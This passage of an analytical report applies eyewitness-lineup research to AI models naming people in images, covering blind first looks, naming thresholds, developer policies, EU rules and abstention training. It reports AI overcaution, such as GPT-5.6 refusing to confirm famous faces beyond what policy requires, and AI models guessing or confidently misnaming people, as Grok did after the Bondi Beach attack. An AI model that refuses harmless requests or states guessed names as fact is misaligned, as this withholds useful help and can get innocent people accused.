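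The fall in filler choices suggests where the extra identifications come from. Kovera and Evelo conclude that administrators who know the suspect mainly convert witnesses who would have picked a filler. The viewing-distance experiment illustrates how damaging this might be. When witnesses there saw all six faces together, 64% identified a guilty suspect and about 7% would have identified an innocent one. If an administrator had persuaded half of the witnesses who chose fillers to choose the suspect instead (an invented figure), identifications would have risen to 72% for guilty suspects and 24% for innocent ones. The increase is larger for innocent suspects because far more witnesses pick fillers when the culprit is absent. If half the suspects were guilty, the accuracy of suspect identifications would have fallen from 91% to 75%. The police would also have lost the warning that those filler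 choices could have given.

Administrators can distort the record as well. They may praise a witness's choice, which inflates the witness's confidence, and they hear what they expect to hear. *Current Directions in Psychological Science* summarises evidence that administrators who know which person is the suspect are more likely to record a tentative remark as an identification when it concerns the suspect than when it concerns a filler.

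Kovera and Evelo call blinding the least studied of the lineup reforms, and the size of its effect varies a good deal. Some studies find an effect only when witnesses see the photographs together, others only when they see them one at a time. *Memory strength and lineup presentation moderate effects of administrator influence* reports an experiment with 313 pairs of administrators and witnesses, in which no lineup contained the culprit. Administrators behaved suggestively more often when they knew who the suspect was, and also when they showed the photographs together. Experiments of this kind need two people for every data point, which keeps them small. In *Eyewitness Identification can be Studied in Social Contexts Online with Large Samples*, Lindsay and Mah propose that several laboratories pool their efforts online.

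Steering can arguably help too. If most suspects are guilty, an officer who nudges witnesses towards the suspect will often nudge them towards the right person, and Amendola and colleagues cite work by Clark and others in which accuracy improved in some circumstances. But the identification would then partly repeat what the police already believed, so a jury that treated it as separate evidence would be counting the same suspicion twice.

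Blind administrators can still influence witnesses. *Presumed-Blind Lineup Administrators Can Influence Eyewitnesses' Identification Decisions and Confidence* (2021) reports two experiments, with 77 and 238 witnesses, in which the culprit was always absent. The witnesses knew that the administrator did not know who the suspect was. Some of them heard a remark such as "It seems like you keep coming back to Number 2." Such remarks changed both whom witnesses chose and how confident they were. One remedy is to let a computer run the lineup. *Eyewitness Identification*, a review of live, photo and video lineups, notes that this reduces or eliminates conversation while the witness is looking.

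### What American police do

Amendola and colleagues sent a survey to 839 US law enforcement agencies, and 187 (22%) replied. The report is recent, but the agencies answered in 2021 and mostly described their practices in 2019. Many of the percentages below are based on fewer than 100 answers. Agencies proud of their procedures may also have been more likely to reply.

| Practice | Share of agencies |
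|---|---|
| Have a written policy on photo lineups | 92% |
| Allow only one suspect in a photo lineup | 88% |
| Warn that the culprit may not be in the photo lineup | 86% |
| Ask for confidence after a photo lineup | 84% |
| Ask for confidence after a showup | 72% |
| Forbid feedback after a photo lineup | 63% |
| Require video of photo lineups | 48% |
| Ask whether anyone has already shown the witness the suspect's photograph | 43% |
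| Tell witnesses not to search for the culprit's picture online | 35% |

Written policies have spread quickly. In a similar survey published in 2013, only 36% of agencies had one for photo lineups. But the share asking witnesses how confident they were after a showup fell from 85%. More than half of the agencies in the new survey hadn't heard of the research linking early confidence to accuracy.

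The survey is least clear about blinding. When asked who knew which photograph was the suspect's, 55% of agencies said the case detective, 27% the lineup administrator, 5% the prosecutor and 13% none of them. Amendola and colleagues infer that the 13% probably use double-blind lineups, but that figure could be far too low. A detective who knows the suspect may hand the lineup to a colleague who doesn't, as recommended, and that agency would be counted in the 55%. The share using double-blind lineups could therefore be anywhere from 13% to about 73%, the total for every answer except the lineup administrator.

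Some agencies said they had trouble finding an independent officer, which is understandable because more than half of those surveyed have fewer than 25 sworn staff. The folder shuffle doesn't require one. The investigating officer puts each photograph in its own folder, shuffles the folders and hands them to the witness one at a time without seeing inside. Among agencies that show paper photographs one at a time, 62% recommend the folder shuffle.

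### Photographs together or one at a time

Several agencies confused blinding with sequential lineups, in which the witness sees the photographs one at a time. Reformers used to recommend the two together, and 61% of the agencies now use only sequential lineups, while 24% use only simultaneous lineups, in which the witness sees all the photographs at once.

The original argument for sequential lineups was that a witness who sees six faces together will pick whichever looks most like the culprit, even if none looks much like him. Early experiments seemed to confirm this. The rate at which witnesses identified guilty suspects, divided by the rate at which they identified innocent ones, was usually higher with sequential lineups.

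But the ratio of correct to mistaken identifications also rises when witnesses merely become more cautious. When shown a single face, a witness with a memory strength of *d′* = 2 and a threshold of 1 accepts 84% of culprits and 16% of innocent people, a ratio of about 5. Raising the threshold to 2 lowers those rates to 50% and 2.3% and increases the ratio to about 22, although the witness's memory is unchanged. Some agencies reported fewer identifications after switching to sequential lineups, which is what a stricter threshold would produce.

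Amendola and colleagues conclude that sequential lineups have no advantage and that simultaneous ones may be slightly better. Three of them have published research supporting that side. They also acknowledge laboratory work that found no difference in *d′*, and a disagreement with Wells over the field data. The International Association of Chiefs of Police treats both methods as valid, and the 2020 recommendations don't choose between them. The case for sequential lineups is much weaker than it was, but the evidence for a simultaneous advantage isn't strong enough to make the choice urgent. Only a third of the agencies knew that anyone had questioned the sequential method.

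### A staged procedure for naming

When someone asks a model to name a person, the user or software that writes the prompt acts as the lineup administrator. A user who types "Is this Anna Berg?" is like an administrator who tells the witness which person is the suspect. A procedure modelled on the police recommendations would have four stages.

1. The software tells the model that the person may be nobody it can name, and that giving no name is an acceptable answer.
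2. The model takes a context-blind first look. It sees the image and a fixed question that contains no names.
3. The software saves the name, or the lack of one, together with the model's confidence and the details it relied on. Nobody can edit this record afterwards.
4. The software then supplies captions, the user's own suggestion and search results, one at a time and labelled by source. After each, it records whether the name or the confidence changed.

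Like the warning to witnesses, the instruction in the first stage can probably make a model more cautious but not better at recognising faces. A tester should therefore count both the correct names and the false names that the instruction prevents.

For the second stage, the software has to withhold any names in the caption, file name, picture and saved notes. The first look should be a single question with no follow-up, because even blind administrators' remarks influenced witnesses. The record should keep the model's exact words, because a person or program that has already seen a name might record "he slightly resembles Anna Berg's brother" as an identification.

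When a name first appears in the fourth stage, the assistant should attribute it to the text that supplied it. It shouldn't present its confidence from the first look as confidence in that text.

For the Bondi Beach errors, a log like this would have shown whether Grok called Ahmed al Ahmed by the hostage's name before or after it read any posts, and which text, if any, introduced the name.

### Sequential unmasking

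Forensic scientists use a similar procedure for similar reasons. An examiner who compares a smudged fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's clear print may begin to see the suspect's features in the smudge. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An official inquiry found that examiners had partly reasoned backwards from his print to the one from Madrid.

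In 2008 a group of scientists and lawyers proposed sequential unmasking for DNA evidence. The analyst interprets the crime scene sample and writes down the result before seeing the suspect's profile. The cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror and his colleagues extended the idea to fingerprints and other comparisons in 2015. Their version lets examiners revise the first analysis after seeing the suspect's sample, but limits the revisions and requires a record of them. In 2021 Dror and Jeff Kukucka broadened it to forensic decisions that don't involve a comparison, and advised laboratories to order information by its relevance, objectivity and power to bias.

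The staged naming procedure uses the same order of work and also keeps a log. The software acts as the case manager, a colleague who knows a case's background information and decides when the examiner may see it.

The analogy between a fingerprint examiner and a model is weaker in two places. A laboratory can withhold the suspect's fingerprint until the examiner has analyzed the print from the crime scene, but no one can withhold a multimodal model's reference material, which is whatever it learned about faces and names in training. The examiner also never needs to know that the suspect has confessed, whereas an assistant may need the caption to give any useful answer. So the main benefit of blinding a model may be a clear account of where the name came from, even when blinding doesn't make the final answer more accurate.

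### Does a blind first look help?

The most direct evidence comes from a test that asked questions about pictures rather than for people's names. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) used 499 AI-generated pictures of odd scenes and 499 ordinary photographs. For each image, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question, the answer visible in the image, and three sentences, of which one was true, one false and one irrelevant. For the odd pictures, the false sentence described what one would normally expect. For example, the false sentence for a picture of someone putting salt in coffee was about sugar.

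In the simplest condition, a model received the picture, the sentence and the question together, with an instruction to trust the picture if it conflicted with the sentence. In the staged condition, the model first described the picture without the sentence and stated its confidence. A second call then received the question, the sentence and that description, but not the picture. Its instructions were to prefer the description if the stated confidence was above 70% and the description contradicted the sentence, and to fall back on the sentence only if confidence was below 40% or the relevant detail wasn't visible in the first call.

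A third condition used the same two stages but showed the model the sentence from the start. Comparing the two staged conditions isolates the effect of blinding. The table gives scores on odd pictures with false sentences.

| Model | Picture and text together | Two stages, text visible throughout | Two stages, blind first look | Effect of blinding (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9% | 63.7% | 84.2% | +20.5 |
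| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3% | 71.7% | 79.9% | +8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 81.8% | 86.4% | +4.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, Thinking | 41.7% | 75.6% | 80.0% | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, Instruct | 77.8% | 64.5% | 68.0% | +3.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3% | 64.0% | 58.8% | −5.2 |

GPT-5.1 improved by 76 points, 56 of which it gained while it could still read the false sentence. Staging also helped most of the models more than blinding did. The smaller effects in the last column could be partly due to chance. Kimi-K2.5 did worse with a blind first look, and the Instruct version of Qwen did best when it was given everything at once.

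Splitting the work into two calls wasn't enough by itself. GPT-5.1 scored only 11.8% with another two-call method, in which the second call lacked the strong instruction to prefer the visual evidence. It scored 73.5% with a single call that made it list the visual and textual evidence separately before answering. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from making the model separate the two kinds of evidence and telling it how to weigh them.

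The blind description was also a poor final answer. When Lai and Huang scored it directly, GPT-5.1 got 49.7%, and the second call improved every model's score by 20 to 44 points. The experiment can't show whether the second call resolved conflicts with the text or just turned a rambling description into an answer.

The wording of the questions makes the scores harder to interpret. Many asked what is usual. One showed a traffic signal with green at the top and asked which colour is usually at the top of a standard signal. The answer key listed green, although "red" is a good answer to the question as written. Even with no text, the six models scored only 9% to 56% on the odd pictures. Some of their errors probably came from reasonable readings of the question, and the second stage's emphasis on the visual evidence may have helped by making clear what the researchers wanted. This can't explain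 the whole effect of blinding, because both staged conditions asked the same questions.

An accurate description of the scene lowered GPT-5.1's score on the odd pictures from 26.3% with no text to 17.8%, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 8.6% to 29.3%. Vague false sentences raised GPT-5.1's score, to 39.1% with hedged wording and 48.3% with a plain but unspecific claim. Its score fell sharply only when the false sentence was detailed and assertive, as false captions often are.

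The results also depended on who wrote the false text. Lai and Huang had GPT-4o rewrite the sentences for 100 of the odd pictures, then retested four of the models.

| Model | Picture and text together | Two stages, blind first look |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 88% | 72% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, Instruct | 84% | 68% |

GPT-5.1's score with picture and text together rose from 8% to 68%, and three of the four models now did better without the staged procedure. A blind first look may not improve a particular model's answers, so a developer has to test it with that model and with false text from several sources, preferably including real posts.

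A test of naming people would need to include strangers and count abstentions separately, whereas Lai and Huang gave half marks for refusals and uncertain answers. The confidence cut-offs of 40% and 70% also need checking against accuracy before a system relies on them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's confidence was so often near the top of the scale that moving a single cut-off anywhere from 0% to 85% in a simulation made almost no difference to its score.

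### What a blind first look can't exclude

Blinding controls only what a model reads during the session. A model can still use a familiar scene to name someone, so the first look should start with the face alone and then move to the whole picture, with a separate record for each.

Even then, the model could repeat a false name it learned in training, and the log would wrongly make the image look like independent evidence for that name.

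## Deciding when to give a name, a shortlist or no name

A log of the model's first look can show where a name came from, but the developer still has to decide whether the assistant should give the name to the user. The developer can't decide this from measured accuracy alone, because a 2% error rate may be fine for film trivia but intolerable for accusing someone of robbery.

### The threshold for naming

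Let *B* be the value of a correct name and *C* the cost of a false one, and count giving no name as zero. If a name has probability *p* of being right, giving it has an expected value of

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*,

which is positive only if

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose a user wants to know which actor appears in a film's publicity still. A wrong answer wastes a few minutes, so *C* might be about equal to *B*. The threshold is then 50%, and a system whose names are right 98% of the time is well above it.

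Now suppose the user uploads footage of an unknown man robbing a shop. A correct name might help the police, though they may find him anyway. A false name could get an innocent man harassed or arrested. If *C* is 99 times *B*, the threshold is 99%, and the same system fails. The average value of each name it gives is

0.98*B* − 0.02 × 99*B* = −*B*,

so an average name does as much harm as a correct one does good.

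Nobody can measure *B* and *C* precisely, and the 99 is only an illustration, but the formula can also be used to work out what a chosen threshold assumes about them. A developer who releases names in robbery cases at 98% accuracy is assuming that the harm of one false accusation is no greater than the benefit of 49 correct names. Users benefit from a correct name while someone else is harmed by a false one, which is a good reason not to let users choose the threshold.

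The probability that a name is correct has to come from tests on similar pictures. In the viewing-distance experiment, accuracy fell from 98% to 71% when only one lineup in 20 included the culprit. Similarly, most people in crime footage are not among those a chatbot could name. Showing that accuracy is at least 99% takes about 300 names without an error.

Giving no name can also do harm. If that harm is *S*, the threshold falls to (*C* − *S*) / (*B* + *C*). For a blind person who wants to know which colleague is in a photograph, *C* might equal *B* and *S* might be half of *B*. The threshold would then be 25% instead of 50%, as long as the assistant makes clear how unsure it is.

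### Shortlists

When no single name passes the threshold, the assistant could offer a shortlist. Suppose the top name is right 70% of the time, and the top five names include the right one 90% of the time. The five-name list misses the right person less often, but it contains 4.1 wrong names on average, compared with 0.3 for the single name. In general, a list of *k* names that includes the right one with probability *q* contains *k* − *q* wrong ones on average.

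This hardly matters for the film actor, because the user can look up five actors without harming anyone. An archivist with an old group photograph can check each candidate against letters, dates and other pictures. But in the robbery case, the list puts at least four innocent people under suspicion. Even if being listed did each of them only a tenth of the harm of being named alone, the total harm would be about 41 times *B*, and the list can't be worth more than *B*.

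Unlike a police lineup, a shortlist has no known-innocent fillers to reveal a wrong choice, and someone who assumes the culprit must be on it may pick the closest match. The assistant should therefore state how often such lists leave out the right person, and should give a list of possible criminals only to investigators who have other evidence to check it against.

A similar problem arises when the model itself has to choose from a list. *Dr. No* (2026), a study of how to make models abstain, uses multiple-choice questions about pictures where the right answer is not among the options, as in a target-absent lineup. A tester could do the same with names by removing the right one from the list and recording how often the model picks another.

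### The wording of uncertainty

An assistant that hedged only when it was likely to be wrong would give users a useful warning, but language models do this poorly. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers to questions, and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. Hedging distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Unhedged answers were right about 60% of the time, which would justify naming the film actor but not anyone whom a mistake could seriously harm.

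The models also did badly on questions that didn't specify their subject. When they answered these anyway, they were wrong 52% of the time, and they stated an assumption or mentioned the missing information in only 27 of 471 answers. "Who is he?" is such a question when the picture shows three men. An assistant should first make clear which man it means.

These tests suggest that developers shouldn't leave the wording of confidence to the model, though the tests didn't involve naming people. The software can instead choose wording based on measured accuracy, such as "In tests, names given at this confidence were right about seven times in ten." The sentence should also make clear whether the name comes from the face or from a caption.

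A name must meet the threshold even when it is hedged. If the assistant writes that the robber "might be" someone, a user can repost the name without the "might". In such a case, describing what the picture shows without naming anyone is safer.

### Three policies

Developers can choose among three broad policies.

| Policy | Film actor in a publicity still | Unknown man in crime footage | Main weakness |
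|---|---|---|---|
| Never name anyone from the face | No name | No name | Withholds harmless and useful names |
| Name only public figures | Named | No name, unless he resembles a public figure | Needs an identification before the rule can apply |
| Name whenever confidence is high enough | Named above a low threshold | Named above a very high threshold | Allows correct names that invade privacy |

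The public-figure rule is partly circular, because the model has to identify someone before it can tell whether that person is public. If it mistakes a robber for an actor, the rule permits the false name, so the rule also needs a confidence threshold. The line between public and private people is also unclear, and a person can cross it within a day. Ahmed al Ahmed was a private shop owner until the Bondi Beach attack, and he was in the news worldwide by that evening.

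A ban on naming people from their faces is the simplest rule to explain, but it is not easy to enforce, because a model such as GPT-5.6 can decline to confirm a face and still infer a name from the scene. A developer who wants the ban to work also has to test for names inferred from clothing and setting.

The third policy makes the best use of a well-calibrated system. It is also the hardest for the developer to implement, because they must estimate how serious an error would be for each use, often without knowing what the user plans to do with the name.

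### What the companies allow

Among the large developers, Anthropic has the strictest published rule. According to its *Vision* guide, nobody can use Claude to name people in images, and Claude refuses to do so. The guide makes no exception for celebrities or for people named in a caption or on a jersey. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also covers customers of other companies that build products on Claude. The version archived by ConductAtlas forbids misusing private information or collecting it without permission, and it counts biometric data and facial recognition as private.

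OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid face recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, and real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces. Police need OpenAI's approval to use its services, and customers may not automate high-stakes law enforcement actions without human review. The policies don't mention naming one person in an uploaded photograph, although a general ban on compromising other people's privacy could cover some cases. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* lists ten limitations, including counting objects and reading rotated text, but naming people isn't one of them.

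OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, is closer to the public-figure policy. The October 2025 version bars models from giving out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online (OpenAI, 2025). They may share information about public figures if it is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. For example, a model may give a mayor's office telephone number but not her personal one. GPT-5.6's refusals to confirm famous faces went further than this rule seems to require.

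The Model Spec also lets a model transform or analyse material that the user has supplied, because the user already has it, as long as the model adds no forbidden content. This exception seems to cover reading out a name printed in a caption or on the back of a jersey, but not working out a player's name from the team and the number 10, because that name wasn't in the picture. For a professional footballer, the name would still be harmless public information, but the same method used on a school team could identify a child.

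Google, Meta and xAI have published more general rules. Google's December 2024 generative AI policy forbids tracking people without their consent or using their biometric data without legally required consent. Meta's 2025 terms for its open Llama 4 models forbid users from inferring private information about people, including their identity, without the legal right to do so. xAI's January 2025 acceptable use policy forbids violating a person's privacy. These rules mainly restrict what users do, and the models can still supply names. Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash often supplied them in Bao and colleagues' tests, and xAI's Grok gave two false names for al Ahmed.

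### Refusal and privacy

The naming threshold treats a correct name as a benefit, which is often false. A man who photographs a stranger on a train and learns her name may be able to find her workplace and home. If a correct name does harm *D* to the person in the picture, the expected value of giving it becomes

*p*(*B* − *D*) − (1 − *p*)*C*.

When *D* is greater than *B*, this is negative for every value of *p*, including 1, so no level of confidence justifies giving the name. A more accurate system is also more useful to a stalker. Calibration measures how often names are right, not whether the person in the picture has agreed to be found or why the user wants to know.

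The other argument for refusing is that rare errors add up. If users uploaded a million pictures of strangers a day and the assistant gave the wrong name for one in 1,000, it would misname 1,000 people daily. Most of those errors might do no harm, but the assistant usually can't tell which picture will end up in a post accusing someone of a crime.

Refusing to name people can also disadvantage blind users. Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces* describes a blind user in 2023 who was disappointed that an OpenAI tool had started to obscure faces. He felt he should have the same access to information as a sighted person. This is a strong argument for naming a politician in a news photograph, whom sighted readers would recognise, but a weaker one for naming a passer-by, whom most sighted people couldn't name either.

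Archivists and journalists can often check a suggested name against documents or other witnesses, so a false one may only waste their time. Identifying a soldier in a photograph from 1916 also raises few of the privacy problems that identifying a living stranger does. But a chatbot can't easily verify that a user is a journalist, and journalists also make mistakes under deadline.

What a model withholds by refusing to name people depends on whom it can recognise. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, said in 2023 that the company's technology could mainly identify public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. It recognised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not his employees. A model like that can correctly name few private people, so its main danger to them is misidentification. The danger to privacy increases once an assistant can search the web for matching pictures.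 In the document accompanying its 2023 vision model, OpenAI described the model's refusals about people as "fairly broad but imperfect".

A partial solution for blind users is a private gallery of photographs of friends and colleagues who have agreed to be included. The assistant could name only those people. A small gallery also keeps false matches rare. With 50 people and a false match rate of one in 100,000 per comparison, about one stranger in 2,000 would match somebody. OpenAI bans only face databases made without consent, so its ban doesn't prohibit such a gallery.

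### Why models guess

Any policy that relies on confidence needs a model that can decline to answer when it lacks the information. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual ways of training and testing models discourage this. The researchers asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

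Kalai and colleagues first show that a model fitted closely to its training text will tend to make errors on facts that follow no pattern, even if the text contains none. Birthdays are an example, because a model can't work out a missing one from the others. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. People's names are similarly arbitrary, since nobody can infer them from facial features. A model may therefore be especially likely to misname people whose named photographs appear only once in its training data, though Kalai and colleagues did not test faces.

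The second part is that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests are rewarding guesses.

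They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question, giving one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know", and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. This scoring is equivalent to the naming rule, because if *t* = *C*/(*B* + *C*), the penalty *t*/(1 − *t*) equals *C*/*B*, the harm of a false name divided by the benefit of a correct one. A tester could ask a model to name the same people at several thresholds and check that it gives fewer but more accurate names as the penalty rises.

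The argument about scoring proves that ordinary scoring rewards guessing, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from that reward. Announcing a threshold helps only if the model can estimate roughly how likely it is to be right, and the evidence on stated confidence is mixed.

### Teaching a model to decline

Many tests of abstention make declining too easy. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) criticises earlier tests for listing "unanswerable" among the options or asking the model directly whether it can answer. Such tests measure whether a model can recognise an unanswerable question when prompted, but a user who asks "Who is this?" gives no such prompt. Some tests also contain unintended clues to which questions are unanswerable. In one set of questions about tables, the makers created the unanswerable ones by blanking out cells, and a simple classifier could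 spot them over 99% of the time without reading the questions. A naming test would have the same flaw if all the strangers appeared in amateur snapshots and all the public figures in professional portraits.

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) trained models to decline questions that couldn't be answered from the picture provided. Models often answer such questions as if they had seen the right picture, an error other researchers have named a mirage. The training set had 3,000 questions from ten fields, including chest X-rays, documents and video. Each question appeared four times: with its own picture, a blank one, another picture from the same field and one from a different field. The model had to answer when given the question's own picture and decline in the other three cases. Before this stage, the researchers trained one part of the model,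 which passes on visual information, to match each question to its own picture.

They applied the method to ten open models. On 1,000 new questions, the mirage rate for blank and wrong pictures fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The table shows the averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they trained four times.

| Picture shown with the question | Mirages before training | Mirages after training |
|---|---|---|
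| Blank | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| From a different field | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| From the same field | 37.5% | 24.4% |

Wrong pictures from the same field were the hardest to reject, much as look-alikes are harder to reject than random strangers. The trained model also declined more often when the picture was the right one. These false abstentions rose from 2.6% to 14.8% on average, ranging from 3.5% to 25% across the four training runs. The share of questions it answered correctly barely changed, so it apparently lost few right answers. Another model, InternVL3-8B, had larger losses. In one run, it cut its mirages to 2.9% but declined 44% of the valid questions, and its accuracy fell from 53% to 36%.

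The kinds of examples the model learned to decline in training strongly affected how often it produced mirages. In a smaller comparison with Qwen, the original model produced them 44.7% of the time. Further training on valid questions alone raised this to 96.4%. Adding text questions that no picture could answer, with refusals as the correct responses, still left the rate at 77.3%. Adding the blank and wrong pictures reduced it to 6.1%. A developer who improves a model's naming by training it only on celebrities with known names may therefore be teaching it to name everybody.

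Telling the original model to abstain when necessary also reduced mirages, to 7.0%, but it then declined 38% of the valid questions. But when the researchers asked for a direct answer, the original model's mirage rate doubled to 89.9%, while the fully trained model's rose only from 13.9% to 15.6%. The trained model would probably be better at resisting a user who demands an answer.

Human checks indicated that the automatic judge overestimated mirages, so the true rates were probably lower both before and after training. A larger problem for naming is that the model has to decline when it doesn't recognize the person, even though nothing is wrong with the image. The closest equivalent for naming would be to train the model on photographs of consenting strangers, including look-alikes of public figures it can recognize, with "I don't know who this is" as the right answer. Developers could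 then adjust how readily the model declines. Ahmed and colleagues did this with one version of Qwen by making it less likely to begin its answer with a refusal, which cut false abstentions from 29% to 10%, with mirages at about 10%.

### The EU's rules

In the European Union, the AI Act takes part of the decision away from developers. It regulates remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Searching a gallery for the man in the robbery footage would fall into this category, but checking that someone is who they claim to be, as at a passport gate, does not. It is less clear whether the definition covers a chatbot that names someone from memory, because the chatbot has no database of faces to search.

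Two bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Nobody may build or expand a face recognition database by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. Police may not use real-time remote identification in public spaces, except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, they need a national law that allows it and approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can seek that approval up to 24 hours later.

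The Act classes other remote identification systems as high-risk. When police search recorded footage for a suspect, they must get approval beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need approval to identify a possible suspect for the first time if they rely on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. They may not make a decision that harms someone legally based only on the system's output.

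At least two people with the necessary training and authority must separately verify a match from a high-risk identification system before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement where lawmakers consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, which include many of the uses where a false name does the most damage.

These high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027.

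Much of the protection comes from having the reviewers work separately. Suppose a match has a 90% chance of being right, and each reviewer confirms 90% of true matches and 20% of false ones. One confirmation raises the probability to 97.6%, and a second independent one raises it to 99.5%, enough to pass the 99% threshold in the robbery case. If the second reviewer just repeats the first one's verdict, the probability stays at 97.6%, which is below the threshold.

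## When a person acts on the name an AI gives

A second opinion on a face match is often not independent. Police who get a candidate from a face search may put that person's photograph in a lineup and treat the witness's choice as confirmation. But the software picked the candidate for resembling the culprit, so if the candidate is an innocent look-alike, the witness may make the same mistake.

### Look-alikes in a photo lineup

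In 2026, Argueta and colleagues tested this with 104 students at the University of Notre Dame. Each participant studied a photograph of a man, then sorted eight other photographs into those that showed him and those that didn't. They couldn't continue until they had sorted them all correctly, which usually took one to five minutes. After a minute's break, they looked at six photographs one at a time, said whether each showed the man, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. They did this for six men.

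Some lineups contained a new photograph of the man. In the others, the researchers replaced him with the look-alike they had found in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 booking photographs. Each man's five fillers stayed the same. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between the man and his look-alike rose from 0.18 in the smallest gallery to 0.25 in the middle one and 0.41 in the largest. The look-alikes' similarity to the fillers hardly changed.

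| Lineup | Trials | Right man chosen | Look-alike chosen | Filler chosen | Nobody chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right man present | 102 | 54.9% | – | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Look-alike from 500 | 208 | – | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Look-alike from 5,000 | 208 | – | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Look-alike from 24,000 | 104 | – | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

Participants chose the look-alike from the largest gallery more than twice as often as the others. The pattern remained when the researchers excluded trials in which someone had changed their mind.

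The comparison is imperfect, however, because only half the participants saw look-alikes from the largest gallery, and that half saw only lineups without the right man. After several of these, they may have become more willing to choose somebody, which could also explain why they chose more fillers. Comparing the look-alike with the average filler in the same lineups largely avoids this problem. Participants chose the look-alike 1.3 times as often as the average filler with each of the two smaller galleries and 2.4 times as often with the largest. The closer resemblance therefore seems to have mattered, although the result for the largest gallery is based on only six look-alikes and 21 choices.

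The participants were students who had studied the faces carefully a minute or so earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to real witnesses. Police galleries are also far larger than the study's. Argueta and colleagues expect larger galleries to produce stronger effects, which is plausible, but nobody has measured how much stronger.

### Did the look-alikes make people more confident?

Argueta and colleagues have much weaker evidence for their further conclusion that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes. When participants chose someone, their average confidence was 5.80 with the smallest gallery, 5.44 with the middle one and 6.18 with the largest. The largest differed significantly from the middle one (p = 0.012) but not from the smallest (p = 0.205). If confidence rose steadily with gallery size, the middle gallery should not have had the lowest average. The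 researchers also made six comparisons among the four kinds of lineup, and a standard correction for that many would require a p-value below about 0.008.

These averages also include people who chose fillers. With the largest gallery, 44 of the 65 choices were fillers, so the figure of 6.18 is a poor measure of how confident people were in the look-alike.

Confidence was still somewhat informative when participants chose someone. Those who did so when the right man was present reported an average confidence of 7.46, well above any other group. When participants chose nobody, their confidence didn't help show whether they were right. It averaged 6.81 when the man was present and between 6.77 and 7.00 when he was absent.

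### How much a witness's choice adds

The table shows how much a witness's choice should change an investigator's mind. Suppose the investigator thinks there is an even chance that the person found by the search is the culprit. Witnesses chose the right man 54.9% of the time and the look-alike from the smallest gallery 8.2% of the time, so the probability of guilt after a choice is

54.9 / (54.9 + 8.2) = 87%.

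For a look-alike from the largest gallery, it is

54.9 / (54.9 + 20.2) = 73%.

More than a quarter of such identifications would be wrong. Because the sample is small, the true share of correct identifications could plausibly be between about 65% and 80%, even counting only the statistical uncertainty in the 20.2%.

A starting probability of 50% may also be too high if the search used a poor image or a gallery that might not include the culprit, so the next table starts from lower probabilities.

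| Probability of guilt before the lineup | After a choice, gallery of 500 | After a choice, gallery of 24,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 73% |
| 25% | 69% | 48% |
| 10% | 43% | 23% |

An investigator using the largest gallery would need to be about 87% sure before the witness chooses in order to be 95% sure afterward. One advantage of a larger gallery is that it is more likely to include the culprit.

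An investigator who treats the search and the witness as independent will overestimate their combined strength. The correct calculation multiplies the prior odds of guilt by two ratios:

P(search finds him | guilty) / P(search finds him | innocent)

and

P(witness chooses him | guilty, search found him) / P(witness chooses him | innocent, search found him).

When a search selects a suspect for his resemblance to the culprit, the bottom half of the second ratio should be the rate at which witnesses choose an innocent man selected the same way. In the lineups from the largest gallery, that rate was 20.2%, so starting from even odds, a witness's choice raises the probability of guilt to 73%. Witnesses chose the average filler in those lineups 8.5% of the time, and they might choose an innocent man whom the police found through an unrelated tip about as often. Using that lower rate for a suspect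 found by the search would overstate the probability of guilt as 87%.

In the extreme case, witnesses could not tell a look-alike from the culprit. They would choose the look-alike as often as the culprit, and their choice would add nothing to the search.

### Examiners who review a list of candidates

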